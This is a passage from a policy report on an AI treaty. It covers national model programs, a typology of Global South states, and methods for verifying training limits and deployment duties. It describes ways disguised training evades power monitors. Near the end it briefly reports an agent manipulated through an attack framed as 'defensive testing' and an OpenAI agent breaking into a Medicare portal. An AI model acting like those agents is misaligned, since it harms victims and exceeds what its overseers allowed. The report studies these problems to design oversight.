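| Switzerland | About $25 million in grants, plus supercomputer time | About 10,000 in the Alps supercomputer | Apertus 70B, 2025 | 6.7 × 10^24 | From scratch |
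| France | Mostly private; Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 | 3,000 H200s for this model | Mistral Large 3, 2025 | About 10^25, if training took four months | From scratch |
| Japan | About $6 billion planned over five years | About 6,000 H200s in a public supercomputer | PLaMo-100B, 2024 | About 1.2 × 10^24 | From scratch |

The budgets are not directly comparable because the Indian figure includes funding for startups and training courses as well as computing, while the Swiss figure leaves out most of the supercomputer's cost.

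Six of the seven countries have clearly trained a sizeable model from scratch, so "deployer" is a poor description of them even though none is at the frontier. They also use foreign models where that is cheaper. The Emirates released K2 Think in September 2025, built on Alibaba's Qwen, and replaced the Chinese base with their own within months. Japanese researchers made the Swallow models by training Llama 2 on about 100 billion more tokens, or 5 percent of the original amount. Under the one-third rule suggested earlier for modified models, Japan would count as an AI-deploying state for Swallow.

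South Korea distinguishes strictly between building a model and adapting one. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, from the national contest because part of Naver's model used weights from Qwen, a Chinese model. The government is therefore unlikely to accept a treaty that requires it to use imported models.

These countries still depend on others because their programs run mainly on American-designed chips. Their ambitions are also modest compared with those of the leading companies. India lent Sarvam, the startup behind its model, 4,096 H100s for six months. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about a week, but a run of 10^26 would take almost two years.

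These governments seem to worry more about being cut off from AI than about winning a race to the frontier. The sudden loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave every importer a reason to want a backup, even a weaker one. If access is their greater concern, a treaty that protected importers from sudden withdrawal would make limits on frontier training easier for them to accept.

### Four types of state in the Global South

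The most systematic attempt to sort these governments comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, place countries by capability and by governance priorities. They assess capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. They infer priorities from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of cooperation. The result is four types:

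- Development-first states want AI mainly for economic and social goals. Most African Union members are in this group.
- Rule-balancing states adapt outside rules on safety and compliance. The example is ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries.
- Sovereignty-shaping states seek control over their own technology and rules. They include India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.
- External-embedding states work mostly through regional and UN bodies. They include Pacific island and Caribbean countries.

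The types help predict which part of a treaty each government would dispute. India would care most about the training threshold, and a development-first state about access and aid. Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will become a "third pole" soon, because its members differ too much in capability and regulatory aims. They expect looser cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable computing, open models and data in local languages. Negotiators would therefore have no single bloc to bargain with, and an offer that persuades India may be of no use to Malawi.

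The typology has several limits. It puts whole regions into one type, although ASEAN contains both Singapore, with its large data centers, and Laos, which told the UN that AI must build local technical capacity. It describes Caribbean states as working within institutions that others built, yet Mottley made one of the plainest demands for a vote on the rules, and Barbados was due to host the scientific panel's November meeting. Cai and Guan also think that a government's capability largely determines which priorities it can pursue, so the typology's two dimensions overlap.

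For treaty purposes, the typology's worst gap is that it covers only Global South countries outside the core of the AI economy. It assigns no type to France, Japan, South Korea or Switzerland, though a role-based treaty would put them in the same class as Malawi. It also leaves out China, even though China often sides with developing countries in other negotiations.

### The demand for CBDR and China's organization

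Some campaigners want to divide duties between richer and poorer countries, as the climate convention does. In July 2026 two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to apply the convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to AI. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) sets out their complaint that a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate AI, while communities in the South supply labor, minerals, land, energy and water without sharing the power. The coalitions also want investment in public computing that the whole world can use.

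Their complaint fits a division by role better than one by wealth. If negotiators copied the climate treaty's lists of countries, China would escape the heavier duties, although Chinese companies are among those accused in the statement. The demand for public computing, however, suits a division by wealth, because it concerns who should pay for the computing and who should receive it.

Some governments share part of the coalitions' view, though the coalitions don't speak for governments. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals at the UN. Giving a cobalt exporter a supplier state's duties would make little sense, since the exporter cannot tell which shipments will end up in AI hardware. A mineral exporter could still use its position to bargain for a share of the benefits.

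China offers these states another venue. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in the city. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Dar told the Security Council that Pakistan had joined as a founding member, and called the organization a concrete step toward AI "for good, and for all".

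The organization's stated aims are international cooperation and global governance of AI, so a state's decision to join does not indicate that it or China would accept limits on training. Membership gives deploying states an alternative if a Western-led treaty offers them only duties. The organization could also help a role-based treaty, because China would find it easier to discuss hosting and misuse duties in a body it helped to create, and many of the other members are states that those duties would need to cover.

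### Designs that could meet the objection

The speeches contain three separate complaints, and no single treaty clause would address all of them: that a treaty might stop countries from building models, that a few governments would make the decisions, and that poorer states would get nothing.

Leaving the class of AI-developing states open to new members would remove the treaty's worst insult to the states outside it. For more than half a century, India has stayed out of the nuclear treaty, which has a closed class of nuclear-weapon states, and it would be unlikely to join another treaty of that kind. With an open class, India could become an AI-developing state on the same terms as the United States. But openness would matter much less if the treaty banned all training above its threshold instead of supervising it, because no new state could then enter the class, while the current leaders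 would keep the strong models they had already trained.

A right to train below the threshold would answer Jaishankar more directly, but its value depends on where the threshold is set. The MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 operations would have forbidden the Swiss, Korean, Emirati, French and Japanese models in the table, and only the Indian one would clearly have been legal. A limit of 10^26 would have allowed all of them. Apertus used only a fifteenth of that amount, but a program that started at its level and quadrupled its computation each year would reach the limit in about two years.

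A fixed threshold gets looser as methods improve, which would help latecomers but might defeat the purpose of the limit. Lowering the threshold to compensate would take away room that India had been promised, and Dar's warning about gatekeeping would look justified.

For this reason, a right to train needs to come with a vote on the threshold. Requiring a majority of AI-deploying states to approve every reduction would be too slow in an emergency. A technical body could instead lower the threshold immediately, and the change would lapse after perhaps six months unless majorities of both AI-developing and AI-deploying states confirmed it. The United States would probably resist even this, given what Kratsios told the Council. It might prefer a vote that can end a restriction to a vote that can impose a new one.

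Poorer states would need computing power and expertise as well as votes and permission to train. Cai and Guan argue that real inclusion means being able to evaluate models, regulate purchases, build datasets and get computing power. Malawi, for example, would need chips to use a right to train below 10^26 operations, and someone to explain the test results before it could vote sensibly on a threshold. Shared computing and a regional testing office would help with both.

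These offers could plausibly bring in India, Pakistan and Malaysia, which complained about being shut out. They would do little to persuade Argentina as long as Milei objects to regulating AI in advance at all. A vote on the threshold would only let his government argue for raising it, so the treaty would have to rely on chip suppliers to keep large unsupervised training runs out of the country.

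## Technical work on checking training limits and deployment duties

The governments that object to a few states setting the rules would object even more if nobody could check that the United States and China were following those rules. An outsider has to learn what computers are doing inside foreign buildings to check a training limit, and what a deploying state's police and regulators are doing to check its duties. Researchers have worked mostly on checking training limits.

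Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks. A verifier must confirm that a state has described its declared AI work accurately, and that it isn't doing large amounts of undeclared AI work, in either known or hidden data centers. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that tap the cables between chips, sensors outside the chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need little new technology, so states could start with them, but whistleblowing and interviews work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to reveal it or lies badly. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

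### Finding the chips

Governments can keep track of new AI chips because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. A registry would give each chip an identity number at the factory and record every later sale or move. Belfield's plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* adds random audits, in which an inspector picks chips from the registry and asks the owner to show them.

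Random audits are efficient. If a fraction *p* of the registered chips is missing, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an owner has secretly moved 200 of its 10,000 chips, 150 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of exposing this.

The registry is weaker for chips that companies have already sold. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100s, they could form 40 clusters, each able to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in four months.

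Satellites can find large data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a small building. With 1,000 H100s, the equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container. One classifier of satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones, though those owners were not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that an owner who did try could keep a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s secret, but intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

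Human inspectors are the simplest solution for declared sites. They would count the chips and install cameras to confirm that the chips stay there. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, this could begin immediately if states let the inspectors in.

Chips could also report their own location. Several servers in known places would send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. If the reply arrives 5 milliseconds after a server sends the challenge, the chip must be within about 750 kilometers of that server, because no signal travels faster than light. The method shows only the chip's general location, which makes it less intrusive than an inspection. But it depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else. The method therefore needs new chips, or an added processor, with better protection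 against tampering.

### Telling training from other work

An inspector who knows where the chips are still has to find out what they are being used for. During training, a chip's power use changes each time it updates the model's weights. In a large cluster, the chips also pause together about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power use rises and falls.

Four recent experiments use these patterns. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) analyzes readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and power, from 1,404 test runs. The classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of non-training work as training. The method adds almost no overhead, but the operator's own software reports the readings, so a treaty could rely on them only if the hardware prevented tampering.

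Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single chip. An inspector could own and guard such a probe. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe with a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested the least intrusive option, one meter on a whole building's power supply.

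| Study | Source of the readings | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters in nine models of chip | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43% to 87% classified correctly |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip | 97% of work classified correctly | 48% to 88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | Probe on one chip | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected |
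| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole building | At least 96% detected | 27% detected in five minutes; 87% within a day |

Kimpson got the best result. His monitor detected all 188 hidden episodes of training in its continuous test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But he ran a small model on a single chip and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the monitor. If a large site had 100,000 chips, each with its own monitor and the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to combine the readings from many chips before acting on any of them.

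The monitor also needs complete and untampered recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings are incomplete, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which the inspectors would notice. If the operator has corrupted them, the monitor can miss training without any sign of failure. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor regularly.

A building meter produces only one stream of data per site. In a stricter test with a full day of monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated honest sites, but nobody has yet repeated the test at a real data center. Other computing work with a regular rhythm can also trigger a flag. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling.

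Even an imperfect monitor reduces the advantage a state would gain by cheating, because disguising training slows it down or requires more computation. The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale tests, the best disguises against the building meter required 93 to 267 percent more computation to reach the same result.

### Re-running part of the declared work

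A sensor can show that a chip is training without showing which model it is training or how much computation the run has used. For that, verifiers have proposed a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting:

1. The operator records every job, including the code, the data and the starting weights. It seals each record with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record.
2. The verifier picks some of the jobs at random.
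3. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats part of each one.
4. If the results match, the verifier adds up the chip time that the declared jobs used and checks that too little remains for a forbidden run.

A verifier can check a training run by repeating short stretches of it. A few steps from a recorded starting point, with the same data in the same order, give the same result except for small rounding differences. Repeating the whole run from scratch would prove little. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different but valid weights.

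The rounding differences also used to be a problem for inference, because an operator could blame them for any mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) showed that they are predictable. The paper's program, running on ordinary processors, reproduced every bit of the calculations from four types of Nvidia chip. The operator has to log its hardware, its software and the number of requests the chip handled at once. The check is then pass or fail, except for some compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

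Re-running declared work matters because energy readings are poor evidence of how much a site has computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a verifier with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. It fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions.

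That is a large improvement, but 5.9 percent of a large site's capacity is still a lot of computing power. A site with 100,000 H100s has a peak capacity of about 10^20 operations a second. If the same bound applied there, the operator might hide 5.9 × 10^18 operations a second, enough for 10^24 operations in two days or 10^26 in about six and a half months. Accounting of this quality might be enough to verify a limit of 10^26 operations, but the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 would need other checks as well.

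The trusted cluster does not exist yet either. Both governments would have to believe that it repeats the work correctly and does not leak a company's weights to the other side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that most technical methods need years of research, although inspectors with enough physical access can often verify the same things. The 2026 experiments have since made the sensors and the re-running more credible, but nobody has tested the whole system on a frontier training run.

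### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At half of an H100's peak of about 10^15 operations a second, which is slightly more than the rate behind the earlier tables, such a cluster does

16 × 5 × 10^14 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second

It would reach the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 operations in about 15 days and its ban threshold of 10^24 in about four years. The exemption is therefore fairly safe today, because few developers would spend four years training the kind of model that was already common when they started.

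Better training methods shorten the time needed. The table shows how long the same 16 chips would take, three years from now, to match a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | About four years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | About 54 days |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^21 | About a week |

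In the last row, the run would fall below the reporting threshold, so the developer could legally build the model on two servers without telling anyone.

Lowering the exemption to four or eight chips would not help much, because clusters of 16 are already almost impossible to find from outside. The draft's research ban could slow improvement in methods, but it is harder to check than a limit on chips, because a researcher can work out a new method on paper and test it on a small machine. A training limit can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, probably by years for the largest models, but cannot prevent it indefinitely.

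### Why an inference center matters to training limits

The same H100 chip can be used to answer customers' questions and to train models. A data center with 100,000 of them, built only to serve customers, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days. If Malaysia hosted such a center and refused inspection, other states could not know whether a foreign developer was training a model there, even if no Malaysian company had ever trained a frontier model. A host state therefore needs to accept some of the same monitoring as an AI-developing state.

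One solution is to limit the connections between chips. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, groups of 128 chips have fast links inside the group and a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry text to and from users but not the large updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would check the cables without needing to see any code. The method suits high thresholds better than low ones, since one group of 128 H100s could still complete 10^24 operations in about six months.

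Negotiators would also have to decide what counts as training. Kimpson labels a reading as training only if the chip completes an update to a model's weights during that reading. But developers use finished models to write training data for new ones, and a center that did this would look like any other inference center. A treaty that limits only the final training run would allow this work, while one that counts all the computation behind a model would require inspectors to ask where the text from an inference center goes.

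### Checking what hosts and suppliers do

Host states' customer checks are easy to audit. An inspector can pick customer files at random, using the same arithmetic as for chips, or try to rent computing power with false papers. From the files, the inspector could tell whether a company asks for identification, but not whether a properly registered customer is a front for someone else. Belfield's plan would also have cloud companies report large jobs for foreign customers. Host states would need to compare these reports, since a customer can divide one large job among providers in several countries.

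Logs of what a model does are more revealing and more intrusive. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a device that sits on every cable between a data center and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic, while the data center's owner keeps the traffic itself. An auditor can later pick a hash and demand the matching data, which goes to a closed facility that checks it without showing it to the auditor. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

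The designers estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has built one yet. Storing the traffic is risky because thieves or the host's own government might want to read it. The treaty would need to limit how long owners keep the data and who may order a check.

### Showing that the declared model is the one running

If state C agrees to import a model after seeing its test results, C needs to know that the supplier is running the model that was tested. Customers can't easily detect mistakes or substitutions. When the maker of the open-weight model Kimi K2 compared companies that offered it, some companies' versions matched the original only 61 to 72 percent of the time on one measure of how the model uses software tools.

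*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a provider is running the model it claims to run by re-running a sample of answers on a trusted copy. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, but two copies using the same random numbers agree on more than 98 percent of tokens. The test detected the substitution of a compressed version of the model almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A regional testing office in Africa could already use a version of this test on open-weight models.

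The office could not do the same for a closed model, because it would not have the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) offers a way to prove mathematically that an answer came from the model the company had committed to, without revealing the weights or the company's hidden instructions. Such proofs used to be impractically slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Song's system took about seven and a half minutes to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is less than a four-thousandth of the size of Kimi K3. At its default settings, the check is meant to catch a company that swaps the whole model, but it tolerates smaller departures from the declared computation.

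Even a perfect proof of this kind does not show what the customer was doing with the model, which is what matters most to a hospital under attack. It also does not cover copies that people run on their own machines.

### Testing incident reports

An incident report is easy to check once it arrives, because it has a date, but missing reports are hard to detect. A state that reports no incidents may have had none, may not have looked for any, or may be hiding them.

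If a company had to warn both its own government and the affected state, the two governments could compare what they had received and when. The treaty's secretariat could also send each state an unannounced test warning and measure how long a responsible official takes to reply. Such a test would have shown the Australian government that urgent news could end up in a public inbox at Services Australia.

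### Proof of an outcome and proof of effort

A state complies with a training limit only if nobody on its territory exceeds the threshold. A violation at today's frontier requires thousands of chips running for weeks or months in known types of building, so inspectors at least know what to look for.

No state can promise that AI will not be misused, and no inspector could confirm it. Victims may not notice an attack or may not know that AI played a part. A low number of recorded crimes could mean that the police are excellent or that no police are working on the problem. A treaty that required states to have no misuse would put every state in breach, and those that reported misuse most honestly would appear to have the worst records.

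Deployment duties should therefore concern effort, which inspectors can measure in several ways:

- They can read the state's laws to see whether attacking a foreign hospital with AI is a crime.
- They can visit the responsible agency, count its trained investigators and check its budget.
- They can send a mock request to preserve evidence and time the answer.
- They can pick real requests from foreign victims and ask what the state did about each one.

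The last test is the most important, because a government that shelters hackers may still have exemplary laws and a well-staffed agency. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, already rates countries separately on whether they have the required laws and whether their systems work in practice.

Suppose Malawi has three trained investigators and answers every foreign request within a day. It has met its duty, even if it still has more AI crime than Estonia. Assessors who looked only at how much AI crime a country has would punish Malawi for being poor, and if they looked only at laws, they might miss a country that ignores half the requests it receives.

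A government's effort also matters for training limits. If inspectors find a secret site, it should close whether or not the host government knew about it. But the penalty should depend on what the government did to find such sites, since even careful states will miss some clusters of 1,000 chips.

### Comparing the two sides

| | Training limits | Deployment duties |
|---|---|---|
| Number to check | Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, by a 2023 estimate; far more if the threshold is low | About 190 governments, plus the cloud companies and suppliers they oversee |
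| Visibility | Good above about 10,000 H100s if nobody hides them; poor below 1,000 | Good for laws and staff; poor for misuse and downloaded models |
| Intrusiveness | High, because inspectors work close to secret models and military sites | Low for audits of agencies; high for logs of what customers do |
| Cost | New sensors and trusted clusters, then inspectors at a limited number of sites | Police, regulators and courts in every country, every year |
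| Reliance on local capacity | Low, because foreign inspectors can do much of the work | High, because only the local authorities can investigate and arrest people |

The last row has the clearest implications for treaty spending. An international agency could send its own inspectors to count chips in Malaysia even if Malaysia had no experts. But the agency could not arrest a gang in state C, so it would have to pay for C's investigators and hope that the government lets them work.

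Verification would also be more intrusive for states that develop AI than for those that deploy it. The United States and China would have to let foreigners near their most valuable technology, which they have never done. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without safeguards could expose secrets and concentrate power in whoever controls it. Deploying states would mostly have to open the files of their police and regulators, and many already accept similar scrutiny from assessors who review their money-laundering controls.

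### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A different approach is to build compliance into the AI itself. The article *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that obey the state that deploys them except when an instruction would breach a particular treaty. If an intelligence service told such an agent to shut down a foreign hospital, the agent would refuse. Other governments might then need to see less of how the service uses its agents, because they would have evidence of what the agents will not do.

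In the article's legal analysis, the agents would interpret the treaty under the ordinary international rules of interpretation, or under special rules with a body to settle disputes. Under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the agents' actions would count as acts of the state that deployed them.

The proposal covers agents deployed by states but not by private users, so it would not stop the gang in state C. It could help with espionage and sabotage by governments, which deployment duties handle badly because a state will not investigate its own spies.

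But other states would need proof that the agent in use is the one they examined. Showing which model is running is difficult when the operator has strong reasons for secrecy. The deploying state could also keep a second agent without the restriction, or retrain an open-weight model to remove it.

An agent that sincerely followed the treaty could still be fooled if a government described an attack as defensive testing, as the operators in the 2025 espionage campaign did. Vague rules would make this worse. An agent is more likely to obey a ban on touching hospital networks than a duty to avoid "overriding risk", which even governments interpret differently.

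Developers also cannot yet guarantee that an agent will stay within its instructions. OpenAI's agent, for example, broke into the Medicare portal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that making agents refuse to violate agreements is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. States could reasonably try the idea now with a short list of absolute bans. They should not accept fewer inspections in return until someone has shown that the agents obey those bans even when a capable government tries to make them do otherwise.
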